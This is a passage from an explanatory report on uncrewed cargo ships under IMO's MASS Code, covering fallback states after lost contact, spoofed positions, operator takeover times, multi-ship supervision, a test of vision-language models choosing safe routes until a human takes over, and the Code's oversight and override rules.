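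A crew can also tighten cargo lashings that work loose in rough weather. The Code requires stability software to measure how violently the ship is moving and suggest a different speed or course. Changing speed or course can reduce the strain on the lashings but can't tighten them. The Code has little else on cargo itself, except that designers should consider special arrangements for securing it, monitoring it and handling emergencies. An uncrewed ship would also need a way to detect when it loses containers overboard, because other ships can hit them.

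### Losing contact outside a busy strait

Losing contact with shore does no damage by itself, and a ship with a crew would carry on sailing. But when an uncrewed ship loses contact, people on shore can no longer steer it or, if software is steering, supervise the software.

The Code requires the connection to keep its full capacity after any single failure, so one broken antenna shouldn't reduce it. It's harder to guard against something that affects every link, like the gulls that nested on Reach Remote 1's antennas. If capacity does fall, the ship has to send the most important data first, probably alarms before video.

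This example of a complete loss uses invented numbers. A container ship is travelling at 12 knots, four nautical miles from the entrance to a busy strait. Under its operational envelope, it may not enter the strait without a working link, or sail anywhere for more than five minutes without one.

| Time since the last message | Distance covered | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 90 metres | After three missed signals from shore, the software treats the link as lost |
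| 90 seconds | 560 metres | A second satellite link and a mobile network have both failed to connect |
| 5 minutes | 1 nautical mile | The ship leaves its envelope and enters a fallback state: it leaves the traffic lane at 6 knots for a waiting area on its chart |
| 25 minutes | 3 nautical miles | It reaches the waiting area and holds position |
| 1 hour | 3 nautical miles | The wind becomes too strong for its thrusters, so it drops anchor, which is its second fallback state |
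| 2 hours | Drifting | The anchor drags, and people ashore start the contingency plan by calling the coastguard and a tug |

If the ship left its envelope and could not enter any fallback state, it would be in what the Code calls an unsafe state. The Code requires an alarm in that case, and a notification whenever the ship enters a fallback state. Neither can reach the operators if the link is down, so they have to treat the loss of contact as an alarm and know in advance what the ship will do.

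SAFEMASS warns that when the link to the ship is restored, operators may receive a flood of stored alarms or see a display that doesn't match the ship's current state. They could then give an order that no longer suits the situation. The experts recommended showing operators what happened while the link was down in a form they can understand quickly, since they may have little time before they need to act.

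A fire or power failure at the control centre could cut off every ship it supervises. SAFEMASS suggests a backup workstation in another place and an emergency button that puts the whole fleet of three ships into minimum risk conditions. The button would need to do different things on different ships, because stopping might be fine for a ship in open water but not for one in the entrance to Gothenburg's harbour.

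### Stop, hold, anchor or continue?

None of the obvious fallback states is safe everywhere.

| Fallback | What it requires | Where it can work | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Plenty of empty sea | Mid-ocean | Near land, or in a traffic lane |
| Hold position | Power, suitable thrusters and a correct position | Sheltered water away from traffic | In strong wind, or after an engine failure |
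| Anchor | Low speed, shallow water and a seabed that grips | Many coastal waters | In deep water, in a narrow channel, or above cables and pipelines |
| Continue | Working engines, sensors and navigation software | In a channel where stopping would block others | On the way into heavier traffic, or with a false position |

A ship that drifts at two knots will reach a shoal three miles away in 90 minutes. If a ship needs to let out five metres of anchor chain for every metre of depth, 275 metres of chain will let it anchor only in water less than 55 metres deep. Many cargo ships have only one propeller and one rudder, so they can't hold their position against a wind from the side.

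The original failure may also rule out some of the options. A ship with a dead engine can't hold position or continue, and a false satellite position makes both dangerous. If only the link has failed, the best choice can change within a few miles. A ship approaching the strait should probably wait outside, while one that has nearly cleared it should probably keep going.

The ship's safety record therefore has to list the conditions for entering each fallback state and, if there are several states, the order in which to try them. Under the Code, no fallback state may create an "intolerable risk". The Code defines that only as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so the flag State has to decide what it will accept for a particular ship and route.

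Under the Code, a ship's response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the environment. The list omits the ship itself, although another passage covers further deterioration in its condition. When there is no crew to protect, running the ship gently onto sand could be better than letting it drift into a wind farm. SAFEMASS includes controlled beaching among its options.

### False positions and hostile commands

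Jamming satellite signals leaves a ship without a position, which its software can easily detect. False signals are worse because the ship still receives a position, but the wrong one, as happened to the tanker near Novorossiysk.

Every few seconds, more often than any officer would, software can compare the satellite position with radar distances to the coast, the depth of the water, and lighthouses that a camera recognises. Suppose false signals move the ship's apparent position sideways at 0.3 knots, or about nine metres a minute. An estimate from heading and speed wouldn't expose the error, because an ordinary current can push a ship sideways faster than that. Radar measurements to a charted lighthouse, accurate to 100 metres, would reveal it in about 11 minutes. Far from land, in deep water, the ship has little to check its position against, although it is also less likely to hit anything.

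An attacker might also send false commands or break into the control centre. The Code requires ships to check that data come from authorised sources, and it requires a separate mechanism for cutting off a centre that an attacker has entered. The ship then stays in a fallback state until a secure centre or someone aboard can take control.

The defence against hostile control is therefore to cut communications deliberately, and it can only be as safe as the fallback state that follows. It also makes an attack easier, because attackers may not need to steer the ship if they can make it stop in a narrow channel. A crew could disconnect the network and steer by hand, but a remote operator can't do this because every command passes through a network.

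The Code also requires ships to detect physical intruders. A camera can alert the coastguard but can't stop people who are already aboard, though pirates would have no crew to take hostage.

### People in the water

Masters have a duty to help people in distress at sea. In June 2025, IMO decided that uncrewed ships must be capable of assisting as well, according to MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). The adopted Code requires each ship to have a rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew, a safe place for survivors to stay, and a way for them to communicate with the remote operations centre.

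The SAFEMASS experts thought that an uncrewed ship might manage a search but not a rescue. Such a ship could search with infrared cameras, relay messages and shelter a liferaft from the wind, but getting people aboard is harder. Someone who has spent an hour in cold water may be too weak to climb a ladder or fasten a sling, and a crew would normally help them. The experts also worried that an uncrewed ship could hit a kayak and sail on because nobody ashore could tell whether anyone was hurt.

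### Collisions and losses so far

Unlike the Mayflower's breakdown, most other published incidents with uncrewed vessels involved a collision, a crowded harbour or a questionable human decision.

The 4.58-metre survey craft X18 sank after colliding with the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend in a wind farm off eastern England on 19 September 2025. The larger vessel took on water but returned to port without help. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) says investigators examined visibility and communication between the vessels, but it gives no cause because the final report is still in draft. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, published by the confidential reporting programme CHIRP, may describe the same accident. It says the crewed vessel was heading into the sun's reflection and its crew did not see the low craft.

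In Baltimore on 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous vessel hit a rowing boat during a test that required its anti-collision system to be off. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that people on a nearby boat were observing the test. The rower jumped into the river just before the impact, which destroyed the rowing boat. The Lake Erie collision three days later caused $100,000 of damage to the recreational boat, according to Swanson (2026) in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*.

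Another case shows how having nobody aboard might encourage people to take risks. CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes* describes a company that extended a mission under commercial pressure, despite its marine team's worries about the weather. The vessel went beyond its planned limits and capsized in busy water on the way home. With a crew aboard, the same decision could have killed someone, but a master whose own life was at stake might have refused to stay out.

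Having a crew aboard would not have prevented every incident. In CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV)*, sailing boats entering a harbour surrounded an uncrewed craft and its support vessel, and neither had room to manoeuvre safely.

These cases can't give an accident rate, because nobody has published how many hours such craft spend at sea. Breakdowns that end with a quiet tow home may also never become public. The vessels are also small. X18 weighed 840 kilograms, whereas each hypothetical SAFEMASS ship could carry about 3,000 tonnes. A ship that large would be far more dangerous if it drifted out of control, and the incidents so far provide almost no evidence of how well its fallback states would work.

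## Can an operator ashore take over in time?

A ship that stops or turns away by itself gives operators ashore more time, but one of them may still have to take control before it hits something. That operator may have been watching a different ship, and may have only a minute or two to understand a situation that software had been handling.

### The operator's desk

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim studies remote operation in its Shore Control Lab. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) describes the screens and controls for one experiment there. One map showed all the traffic in a canal, smaller maps zoomed in on each ferry, and the operator used a main view for steering. A joystick controlled course and speed, and a panel switched between automatic and manual control.

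Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a working centre whose screens show alarms, camera pictures and plans of each ship. The developers also want "traffic light" displays so that one person can see at a glance which ship in a fleet needs attention.

An operator can be involved at three levels. At the most distant level, they set goals for a fleet, such as when each ship should arrive and which ones should wait for better weather, and software works out how to meet them. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea* describes growing interest in using shore centres to oversee and coordinate fleets in this way. At the second level, the operator corrects one ship's plan, for example by rejecting a proposed turn, while software continues to steer. At the third, the operator steers the ship.

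A 30-second communication delay hardly matters when an operator ashore is setting an arrival time, but it makes direct steering very difficult. *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026), a presentation on research for Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme, describes a test in which officers handled a simulated ship with this delay. At 10 knots a ship moves about 150 metres in 30 seconds, so an officer who saw the bow swinging too far would be reacting to a swing that had happened 150 metres back.

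Kato divided the work between two remote operators. One kept watch, reported signs of danger and steered when told to, while the other decided when and how to avoid other ships. Commands from a qualified person aboard the simulated ship took priority over the remote operators' commands, which took priority over the software's.

### What people lose and gain ashore

An officer on the bridge can feel the ship heel, hear the engine change and smell smoke. Arholm (2019) calls what people learn this way "ship sense" in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a master's thesis based on work at the Dutch institute MARIN. An operator ashore has to get the same information from a screen. Arholm cites interviews with six bridge officers that produced a list of 165 pieces of information a shore centre might need. For six ships that would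 be 990, far more than anyone could follow, so designers have to decide what to hide until it is needed.

Video also shows less than the view from a bridge window. A ten-metre boat two nautical miles away spans about 0.15 degrees. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees, the boat is about five pixels wide. An officer on the bridge with good eyesight would see it roughly twice as sharply. The officer might also notice movement out of the corner of an eye, in a direction not shown on any screen.

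According to Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design*, researchers at NTNU wanted a workstation that would make operators feel connected to a distant vessel. Copying a ship's bridge does not seem to be enough, since Arholm reports that another team tried it and found it ineffective.

Working ashore has advantages too. Operators can sleep at home and hand over to a rested colleague. The European research project MUNIN suggested a chain of centres around the world, so that operators would only work in daylight. This could reduce fatigue, but each ship would pass from one centre to another at least once a day, and operators could forget to mention something at each handover.

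Specialists are easier to reach ashore, as they are at the survey company Ocean Infinity. MARIN compared two ways of organising a ship's operations in a naval simulator trial. Participants had a lower workload and performed better with specialised workstations and active remote technical support, although the results are preliminary. A shore centre can also record everything, so an operator who has just turned to a ship could replay the last few minutes, if there is time.

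### Six minutes

Suppose an uncrewed ship and another ship are heading straight towards each other at 10 knots each, so they are closing at 20 knots. If the uncrewed ship's software raises an alert when they are two nautical miles apart, there are six minutes left before they collide.

| Stage | Time taken | Time left | Distance left, nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert sounds | – | 6 min | 2.0 |
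| The operator notices it | 20 s | 5 min 40 s | 1.9 |
| Finds the right ship on the screens | 25 s | 5 min 15 s | 1.75 |
| Rebuilds situational awareness | 2 min | 3 min 15 s | 1.1 |
| Decides what to do | 1 min | 2 min 15 s | 0.75 |
| Takes control and gives the order | 15 s | 2 min | 0.7 |
| The ship responds | 2 min at most | 0 | 0 |

The human stages take four minutes, leaving the ship two minutes to turn. If the ship could turn 45 degrees instantly at the moment of the alert, it would pass about 0.77 nautical miles from the other ship. The same turn four minutes later would reduce that distance to 0.26 nautical miles (about 470 metres). A real ship takes time to start turning, so it would pass even closer.

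A second ship under the same operator might raise an identical alert at the same moment. If the operator dealt with the first ship before the second, the second would have only two minutes left before colliding. The operator needs four, so the order to turn would come two minutes after the collision. The first ship might also need steering for a while, which would delay the operator further.

Better equipment could shorten some stages. A screen that automatically opened the right ship's display might save most of the 25 seconds spent finding it. But a louder alarm would not help the operator rebuild awareness any faster, and that stage takes half of the operator's time in this example.

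### How long people need

The few measurements and estimates of takeover time range from seconds to several minutes, partly because they cover different tasks. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels which suggest that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations.

For larger ships, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) reports 47 master mariners' estimates of how long they need to take over when a junior officer calls them to the bridge. The ship has been running without them, so they have to catch up much as a remote operator would. On average, they estimated needing 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand enough to decide what to do. In their most stressful calls, they recalled taking an average of 3.1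 minutes and having 8.1 minutes available.

Those averages leave five minutes to spare, but some masters said they could need as long as ten minutes in an emergency, which would be too long if they had only eight. More experienced masters did not report being any faster. An operator already at a desk would not have to walk to the bridge, but would have no officer there to explain the problem.

The officer's explanation at handover seems to matter. Of the 37 masters who answered this part of the survey, 27 said the officer's handover had been effective in the most stressful situation, while 18 said the same about the bridge alarms. The masters were answering from memory and may have judged a colleague more kindly than a machine. Still, an officer can say "the fishing boat on the left has just turned towards us", which is more useful than a buzzer and a code.

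An operator who understands the situation can still make a poor decision. In a Norwegian simulator experiment, seven deck officers had one to two minutes to judge each of eight manoeuvres that an autonomous system proposed, and were supposed to intervene only when necessary. They did well in simple traffic. In one harder scenario, five of the seven officers intervened when experts thought they didn't need to, and two of those five brought their ship close to another without realising it. Officers who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others, so an operator's confidence may be a poor guide to whether they should take over.

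### Two boats in a canal

The Shore Control Lab experiment measured what people did when they took over a simulated milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal. Sixteen of the 32 participants were licensed navigators, and the other 16 regularly played computer games.

In each test, the ferry detected an approaching boat and stopped to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat. The participant had either 20 or 60 seconds to take control and move the ferry out of the way. The second boat was travelling at about 5 knots, so it was roughly 50 or 150 metres away when the danger began.

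The researchers also varied how long participants had been watching before this happened (5 or 30 minutes) and whether the system warned them. Some participants supervised one ferry in light traffic, and others supervised three ferries in heavier traffic.

The boats collided before the participant took control in ten sessions, and afterwards in three more. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same experiment and reports that each participant handled two interventions. If Cheng and colleagues analysed all 64 interventions, about one in five ended in a collision.

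The time available had the largest effect on takeovers, followed by the complexity of the task and then the warning. Cheng and colleagues estimated a 31 percent chance that an operator supervising three ferries would fail to take over in time. Ten failures in 32 sessions would give that figure, so all ten of the early collisions may have happened in sessions with three ferries.

Participants with three ferries also had to monitor fifteen boats, while those with one ferry had fewer than ten, so the experiment can't separate the effect of supervising more ferries from the effect of busier traffic. A larger fleet would often mean busier traffic too.

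Navigators and gamers performed about equally well. Veitch and colleagues also found that longer monitoring affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance. However, half an hour of monitoring is short compared with a working shift, and people who come to a laboratory expect something to happen, so this result doesn't rule out the loss of vigilance seen on crewed bridges.

The operator of a small canal ferry also has less time to react than a cargo ship's operator, but a much more responsive vessel. The results are good evidence that time pressure and extra ships make takeovers worse, but they can't show how often an operator would fail to save a container ship.

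### How many ships can one person supervise?

MUNIN suggested that each operator monitor six ships, looking closely at each one for five minutes and then watching all six less actively for half an hour. Each ship would therefore get close attention for about five minutes an hour. Arholm points out that the project's report marked the results as inconclusive and did not explain how the project had chosen or tested the figure of six ships.

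Arholm divided 13 people into groups that watched one, three or six simulated ships. Each person went through four scenarios, three of which included a deliberate incident. Those who watched three or six ships reported lower situational awareness and a higher workload than those who watched one. The study can't establish how many ships one person can safely watch, because a typical group had only four or five people and participants rated themselves. It also tested the first version of one control centre's screens, and better screens might have changed the results.

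*Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026), another MEGURI 2040 presentation, reports a more encouraging result. A captain monitored recorded data from four ships while sensors tracked the captain's eye movements and heart activity. The captain's mental workload stayed stable, and where the captain looked depended on how congested the waters were. But a recording can't respond to commands, so the experiment did not test whether the captain could take control of one ship while watching the other three.

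Companies are already testing whether one operator ashore can support more vessels. In July 2025, Massterly, whose centre is described above, received approval to support one vessel from shore, and that October it received approval for two per operator. In February 2026 it began a trial with three, the container ship Yara Birkeland and two vessels named Marit and Therese. All three had crews on the bridge, and the person ashore talked to them throughout. The project's name, Chief-to-Shore, and its emphasis on engineering suggest that it mainly moves the chief engineer's work ashore. That work is easier to share between ships than collision avoidance.

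| Trial | Ships per person | Did it test takeovers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues, 32 people | 1 or 3 | Yes, in a simulator | Worse with three |
| Arholm, 13 people | 1, 3 or 6 | Yes, in a simulator | Lower self-rated awareness with three or six |
| Murai, a captain | 4 | No, used recorded data | Stable workload |
| Massterly, at sea | 3 | No, crews were aboard | Workboat365 gives no response times |

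In late 2025 Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one person could reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

The more ships an operator monitors, the more likely it is that alerts will overlap, even if the operator is fast and alert. Suppose each ship raises an alert at random, once every two hours on average, and each alert keeps the operator busy for ten minutes. The chance that another ship raises an alert during those ten minutes is about 8 percent with two ships, 15 percent with three and 34 percent with six. Real alerts would probably come in clusters, because one fog bank or failed satellite link can affect several ships at once.

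The right number of ships per operator also depends on how closely the operator controls each one. One person could probably set arrival times for twenty ships, but can steer only one at a time. A centre that usually assigns six ships to each operator could keep a second person free to take over any ship that needs help while the first operator is busy. That would reduce the savings on crew, but the second person could cover for several operators.

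### Software that acts while the operator catches up

Ordinary collision-avoidance software calculates how to miss an object, which doesn't help much if the object signals a different danger. A flag on a buoy can mean that divers are underwater nearby. The boat should then keep well away, even though the water around the flag looks clear.

Christensen and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in words, could choose a safe action in such cases until a person took over. After an alert, their program finds the water in a single camera image and draws up to 15 numbered straight routes across it. The model chooses a number, or zero to hold position. The boat then moves at one knot until the operator takes control. If the model gives no usable answer, the boat holds position.

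The test used 40 harbour scenes, ten each of diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The photographs of flags and people were real, but the researchers added the fires and signs with image-editing software. At least 11 people judged the routes in each scene, and a route counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of them approved of it. The strongest model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-5, for which the researchers took the majority choice from three attempts.

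| Method | Chose an acceptable action | Chose one of the best actions | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | Almost none |
| Always take the route furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | Almost none |

The model did better than the two simple rules, but with only 40 scenes its advantage is uncertain. Its true rate of acceptable choices could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 80 percent, which overlaps the ranges for both rules. In about 13 of the 40 scenes, it chose an action with less than 60 percent approval.

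Models were better at describing a hazard than at choosing a route. GPT-5's descriptions scored highest, averaging 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but took at least 30 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. A version of GPT-5 awarded these scores by comparing the descriptions with answers that people had written, so the scoring may have favoured GPT-5's descriptions. The models had the most trouble with diver flags, which they often mistook for ordinary buoys. Nearly all the models recognised the fires, which may have been easier to spot because image software had added them.

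For the ten fires, the researchers also simulated the boat's movement. After a minute, GPT-5's choices had taken it 3.5 metres further from the fire on average, while keeping course had taken it 4.3 metres closer. The results for GPT-5's choices ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. In the first ten seconds, the boat moved slightly closer on average. These distances are small because the boat was moving at only one knot and the fire stayed still.

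The researchers then ran the system five times on a real boat near a diver flag. Each time, the system chose a route and explained its choice, and the operator took control by joystick and brought the boat to the dock. The delay was about 30 seconds because the researchers had picked a slower model that was good at recognising diver flags. A ship at 12 knots would cover about 185 metres in that time.

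In the sea trial, a person raised the alert by hand. On an uncrewed ship, other software would first have to detect that something was unusual, which is one of the hardest steps. The researchers tested such an alarm separately, but only on a small sample. The trial's five runs therefore show that the handover can work once an alert exists, but they are too few to show how often it would fail. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the accuracy and delay figures are probably out of date.

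### Earlier alerts and better ones

The most direct way to give an operator more time is to alert them earlier. In Kato's simulator, the software alerted the operator when it predicted that another ship would pass within 0.7 nautical miles ahead, or 0.2 to the side or astern, in less than 12 minutes. (It could also use limits based on the ship's length.) At a closing speed of 20 knots, the gap between two ships shrinks by four nautical miles in 12 minutes, twice the distance in the example above.

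But predictions are less accurate further ahead. If the software misjudges the direction of the other ship's relative movement by three degrees, its estimate of the passing distance will be off by about 0.1 nautical miles at a range of two miles and 0.2 at four. At the longer range, the error is as large as Kato's limit for ships passing to the side. More alerts would be for ships that were going to pass safely, and operators who get too many of these may stop taking alerts seriously.

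The Trondheim experiment is evidence that a warning helps and that having 60 seconds is better than having 20. It didn't test how people respond after a week of false alarms.

An alert's content may matter as much as its timing. Christensen and colleagues asked the operators in their five sea-trial runs what they needed. The operators preferred short phrases to dense text. They also wanted the hazard and its distance marked on the camera picture, because they had to keep looking back and forth between it and the map. Knowing when the system had last detected the hazard would have made them more confident.

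Software might also explain why it chose one manoeuvre over another. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) showed participants such explanations and asked them to accept or decline proposed manoeuvres in four encounters, two of them with several vessels. It did not measure how quickly they reacted. An explanation that improves a decision but takes 40 seconds to read might not be worth the delay when the ship has two minutes left to act.

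### Who has control?

During a takeover, the operator also needs to know whether the ship is responding to their commands. The crew of the Manawanui didn't know that the autopilot still had control, and an operator ashore could make the same mistake after selecting the wrong ship or leaving a switch in the wrong position. The operators in the Norwegian sea trial wanted the screen to always show who had control.

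Their boat changed from automatic to manual control gradually. Christensen and colleagues give the formula that combined the two sets of commands, where *α* rises from 0 to 1 during the change:

combined command = (1 − *α*) × software's command + (0.5 + 0.5*α*) × operator's command

This lets the operator influence the boat at once without a sudden jerk. But if the software is pushing the boat to port with full force and the operator pushes to starboard just as hard, the combined command starts at half force to port. The two cancel out when *α* reaches one-third, and after that the boat pushes to starboard. An operator who didn't know this might think the joystick had failed. A message that control was still changing over would help, although the trial didn't compare operators with and without one.

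### Practice and time at sea

Practice is an obvious way to maintain skills that operators seldom use. Arholm describes a study of 12 people in which all but one of those without specific training missed an automation failure that triggered no alarm. This suggests that people can learn to look for such failures, though the groups were very small.

Opinions differ on whether operators also need years at sea. Kato asked 16 officers, 11 of whom had at least five years' experience, which skills a remote operator needs. They stressed experience aboard ship, and Kato concluded that the person who decides how to avoid a collision may need more than five years at sea. However, the gamers in the Trondheim study did as well as the navigators.

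These findings are compatible because moving a small ferry out of the way of one boat mainly requires quick reactions and a feel for the controls, while choosing a cargo ship's route through several other ships requires knowing what their crews are likely to do. But Kato's evidence is the opinion of people who had spent their careers at sea, and testing that opinion would require giving captains and novices the same coastal traffic to handle. Neither experiment measured how often a trained operator needs to practise.

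### A ship that can wait

All of these remedies are meant to help the operator respond faster or start earlier. A ship that can stay safe while it waits depends less on a quick response. In the six-minute example, if the uncrewed ship could stop at once when it raised the alert, the ships would close at 10 knots instead of 20, and the operator would have 12 minutes. If both of the operator's ships did this, the second would have eight minutes left when the operator turned to it, instead of two. The gain would be smaller in practice because a ship takes time to stop, and a stopped ship would still be in the other ship's path.

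The Norwegian trial tested a version of this at one knot in a sheltered harbour. For large ships, it depends on fallback states that have little operating record. In a study of remote navigation on inland waterways, MARIN was especially concerned about a total loss of the data connection, because nobody ashore could then take over, however quickly they reacted. MARIN concluded that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track.

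## What human oversight do the rules require?

Most of the MASS Code's rules on human oversight describe what people should be able to do, and the flag State judges whether the owner has made it possible. For example, the Code requires that people have "ample time" to take over a ship but doesn't specify how long that is. An operator ashore may need three minutes or ten, and the flag State has to decide how much time is ample for each ship.

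### Which ships the Code covers

The Code covers cargo ships that come under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. These are generally ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. The Code also covers the remote operations centres that serve them. It applies to a ship's autonomous and remotely operated functions, even if a crew aboard handles everything else. However, it applies only where the flag State considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. IMO excluded warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships in non-commercial service.

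Few of the autonomous vessels now operating meet all these conditions, so most remain under national rules. Japan's four ships sail between Japanese ports, and one carries passengers. Reach Remote 1 is too small, and the research craft on Lake Erie was too small and government-owned.

The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" where a binding rule would use "shall". A flag State can still make these provisions conditions of its approval. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, a legal commentary on the final text, Leite Neves da Luz argues that before binding rules arrive, such approvals may shape what governments and industry consider reasonable.

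### What the people in charge must be able to do

The main provisions are in section 8.7. Crew and remote operators responsible for managing the ship's operations should be able to understand the system's output, supervise the system, check its decisions "as appropriate", and override it if necessary. They need "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and take control. They should also "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task".

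Nobody could meet that last condition if it were read literally, because taking over a ship in a crowded strait always carries some risk, as the experiment with canal ferries showed. The Code's chapter on software has a more realistic standard, under which people should be able to take over in a time frame that "minimizes risk and disruption". A flag State's decision could depend on which passage it applies. A system fails the stricter standard if operators take over safely in only 95 of 100 simulator trials, but it might meet the software chapter's standard if no practical improvement would raise that number.

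The amount of human involvement also varies between functions. When people give the navigation software a voyage plan, the software shouldn't be able to use or change the plan until the master has checked and approved it. But the software can follow the route and avoid other ships without further approval. For example, if the plan allows the ship to stray up to two miles from its track, the software could turn a mile to starboard to avoid a ferry. If a fishing fleet blocked the whole corridor, the software would have to alert the master, who would need to approve a new plan.

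**Override.** Wherever someone can control the ship's navigation, they should also be able to override the navigation system. The override should be simple to operate, immediate, and independent of that system. For example, a switch on the bridge that disconnects the navigation computer and returns the rudder to the steering wheel would qualify. A menu on the computer's own screen wouldn't be independent, because it would stop working if the computer froze.

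These conditions are harder to meet from shore. An override sent with the 30-second delay in the Japanese simulator test would not be immediate. A remote override can be independent of the navigation software but still depends on the communications link. The Code sets no maximum delay, but it requires a connection good enough for safe operation, taking delay into account.

The Code also allows only one place to control the ship at a time, and requires displays aboard and ashore to show which one. This would not have been enough for the crew of the Manawanui, who were in the right place but didn't know that the autopilot was still steering. A separate provision comes closer to addressing their problem by requiring timely indicators of what the system is doing, but it doesn't specify a warning for someone who moves the controls while software is steering.

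### Can software act alone if someone must always be ready?

In its commentary on the draft Code, the NUS Centre for International Law said that the definition of "autonomous", which refers to acting without human intervention, appears to contradict the requirement for human oversight and control. The Centre questioned whether a completely autonomous function could exist in practice under these rules, and cited the requirement for minimum safe manning as a further reason for doubt. The adopted text weakens the manning argument, because the document that sets a ship's minimum staffing can assign a role to a remote operator.

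The requirements for full automation and human oversight are compatible if full automation means that the machine can operate by itself and oversight means that a person can intervene. An ordinary autopilot holds a course by itself, but an officer can switch it off. Similarly, collision-avoidance software could turn the ship by itself while a person stayed ready to intervene.

This leaves open how closely the person has to watch. An owner might want operators to supervise by exception, which means attending to a ship only when it raises an alert. Engineers on ships with unattended engine rooms already rely on alarms at night. The Code doesn't mention supervision by exception, but several passages seem to allow it. Operators need to check decisions only "as appropriate". The Code defines an "agent", which can perform or supervise control actions, as either a person or software. Its framework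 for describing a ship's operations allows supervision by "human and/or software". For the system that monitors stability, the Code explicitly accepts continuous supervision by either a person or an independent function.

Other passages suggest closer supervision. People should "always" be ready to take over, which includes the time before an alert. They should be able to verify the system's behavior "at any time". The Code also requires an effective watch, with duties designed to keep people attentive. It requires compliance with COLREG too, which calls for a proper lookout at all times.

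The text therefore probably permits an operator to do other work between alerts, but not a remote operations centre with nobody on duty. Whether a particular arrangement is acceptable depends largely on time:

warning time ≥ time the person needs + time the ship needs

Suppose an alert comes 12 minutes before a collision and the ship needs two minutes to turn clear. The officer then has ten minutes to take over. An officer who needs three would have seven to spare. Some masters in the takeover survey thought they might need all ten, which would leave no margin, and a flag State could hardly call that "ample time".

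One operator also probably cannot always be ready to take over any of six ships. At the alert rate in the earlier hypothetical example, an operator with six ships would be busy about half the time, and one with two ships about a sixth of the time. If "always" has its ordinary meaning, the centre needs someone else who can step in. The Code also requires that a workstation showing alerts for several ships be able to transfer selected ships' alerts to another workstation. Having a reserve operator would therefore fit the text better than having one person work alone.

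Leite Neves da Luz is more concerned with whether the responsible person has the means to act than with whether the definitions conflict. The commentary calls the danger a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for a ship without enough information, time, authority or control. This reading of section 8.7 is practical because a flag State can test for the gap by measuring what operators manage to do in a simulator.

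Another demanding rule is that software should be explainable in all its decision-making. Nobody can give a useful account of every calculation in a neural network, but on Leite Neves da Luz's reading, the explanation only has to let a person judge whether an output is reliable in the current conditions. If a camera system reports empty sea, for example, the operator needs to know whether visibility has fallen below the range its designers tested it for.

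### One master, aboard or ashore

Every ship under the Code has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any moment. This would allow the chain of control centres around the world that the European project MUNIN suggested. Each new master would need enough time to become familiar with the ship, the centre and the current situation before taking command.

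The master may be ashore only if there are no crew or other people aboard the ship. Nautilus International's *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee* (2025) reports that IMO made a firm decision on this in June 2025. Nautilus, a seafarers' union, had argued strongly for it.

Some owners might prefer to keep two engineers aboard to repair machinery while the master commands from shore, but the rule prevents this. An owner who wants to keep the engineers aboard has to keep a master there as well, and may decide to take everyone off instead. With no one aboard, a fire or a flooded engine room could be harder to deal with. But engineers facing a fire have good reason to want someone in authority who can see it and shares the danger.

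The wording also seems to cover people who come aboard unexpectedly. An uncrewed ship that rescues people from the sea has people aboard but no master. IMO presumably didn't intend to require a master aboard in that case, because another chapter provides for survivors to communicate with the remote operations centre. The mandatory version could make the exception explicit.

The Code doesn't settle whether one master can command several ships at once. It allows only one master per ship, but it doesn't limit a master to one ship. According to a draft submission from Germany in the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), an IMO working group had supported the idea in principle but left the conditions for later. The draft suggested keeping existing safe-manning principles for now and studying the idea during the "experience-building phase",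 a planned trial period for the voluntary Code. Nautilus reports that IMO deferred the discussion until that phase.

Emergencies are the main difficulty when one master is responsible for more than one ship. Under the Code, when a ship raises an emergency alarm, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A master could not do this for two ships at once, for example if both were on fire, or if one was on fire and the other was in a near-collision.

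### Does a shore centre count as part of the bridge?

Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those required by STCW, the 1978 convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping. They also need training in remote operation and must become familiar with the particular ship and centre. The gamers who did as well as navigators in the canal experiment would still need a seafarer's qualifications to run a cargo ship.

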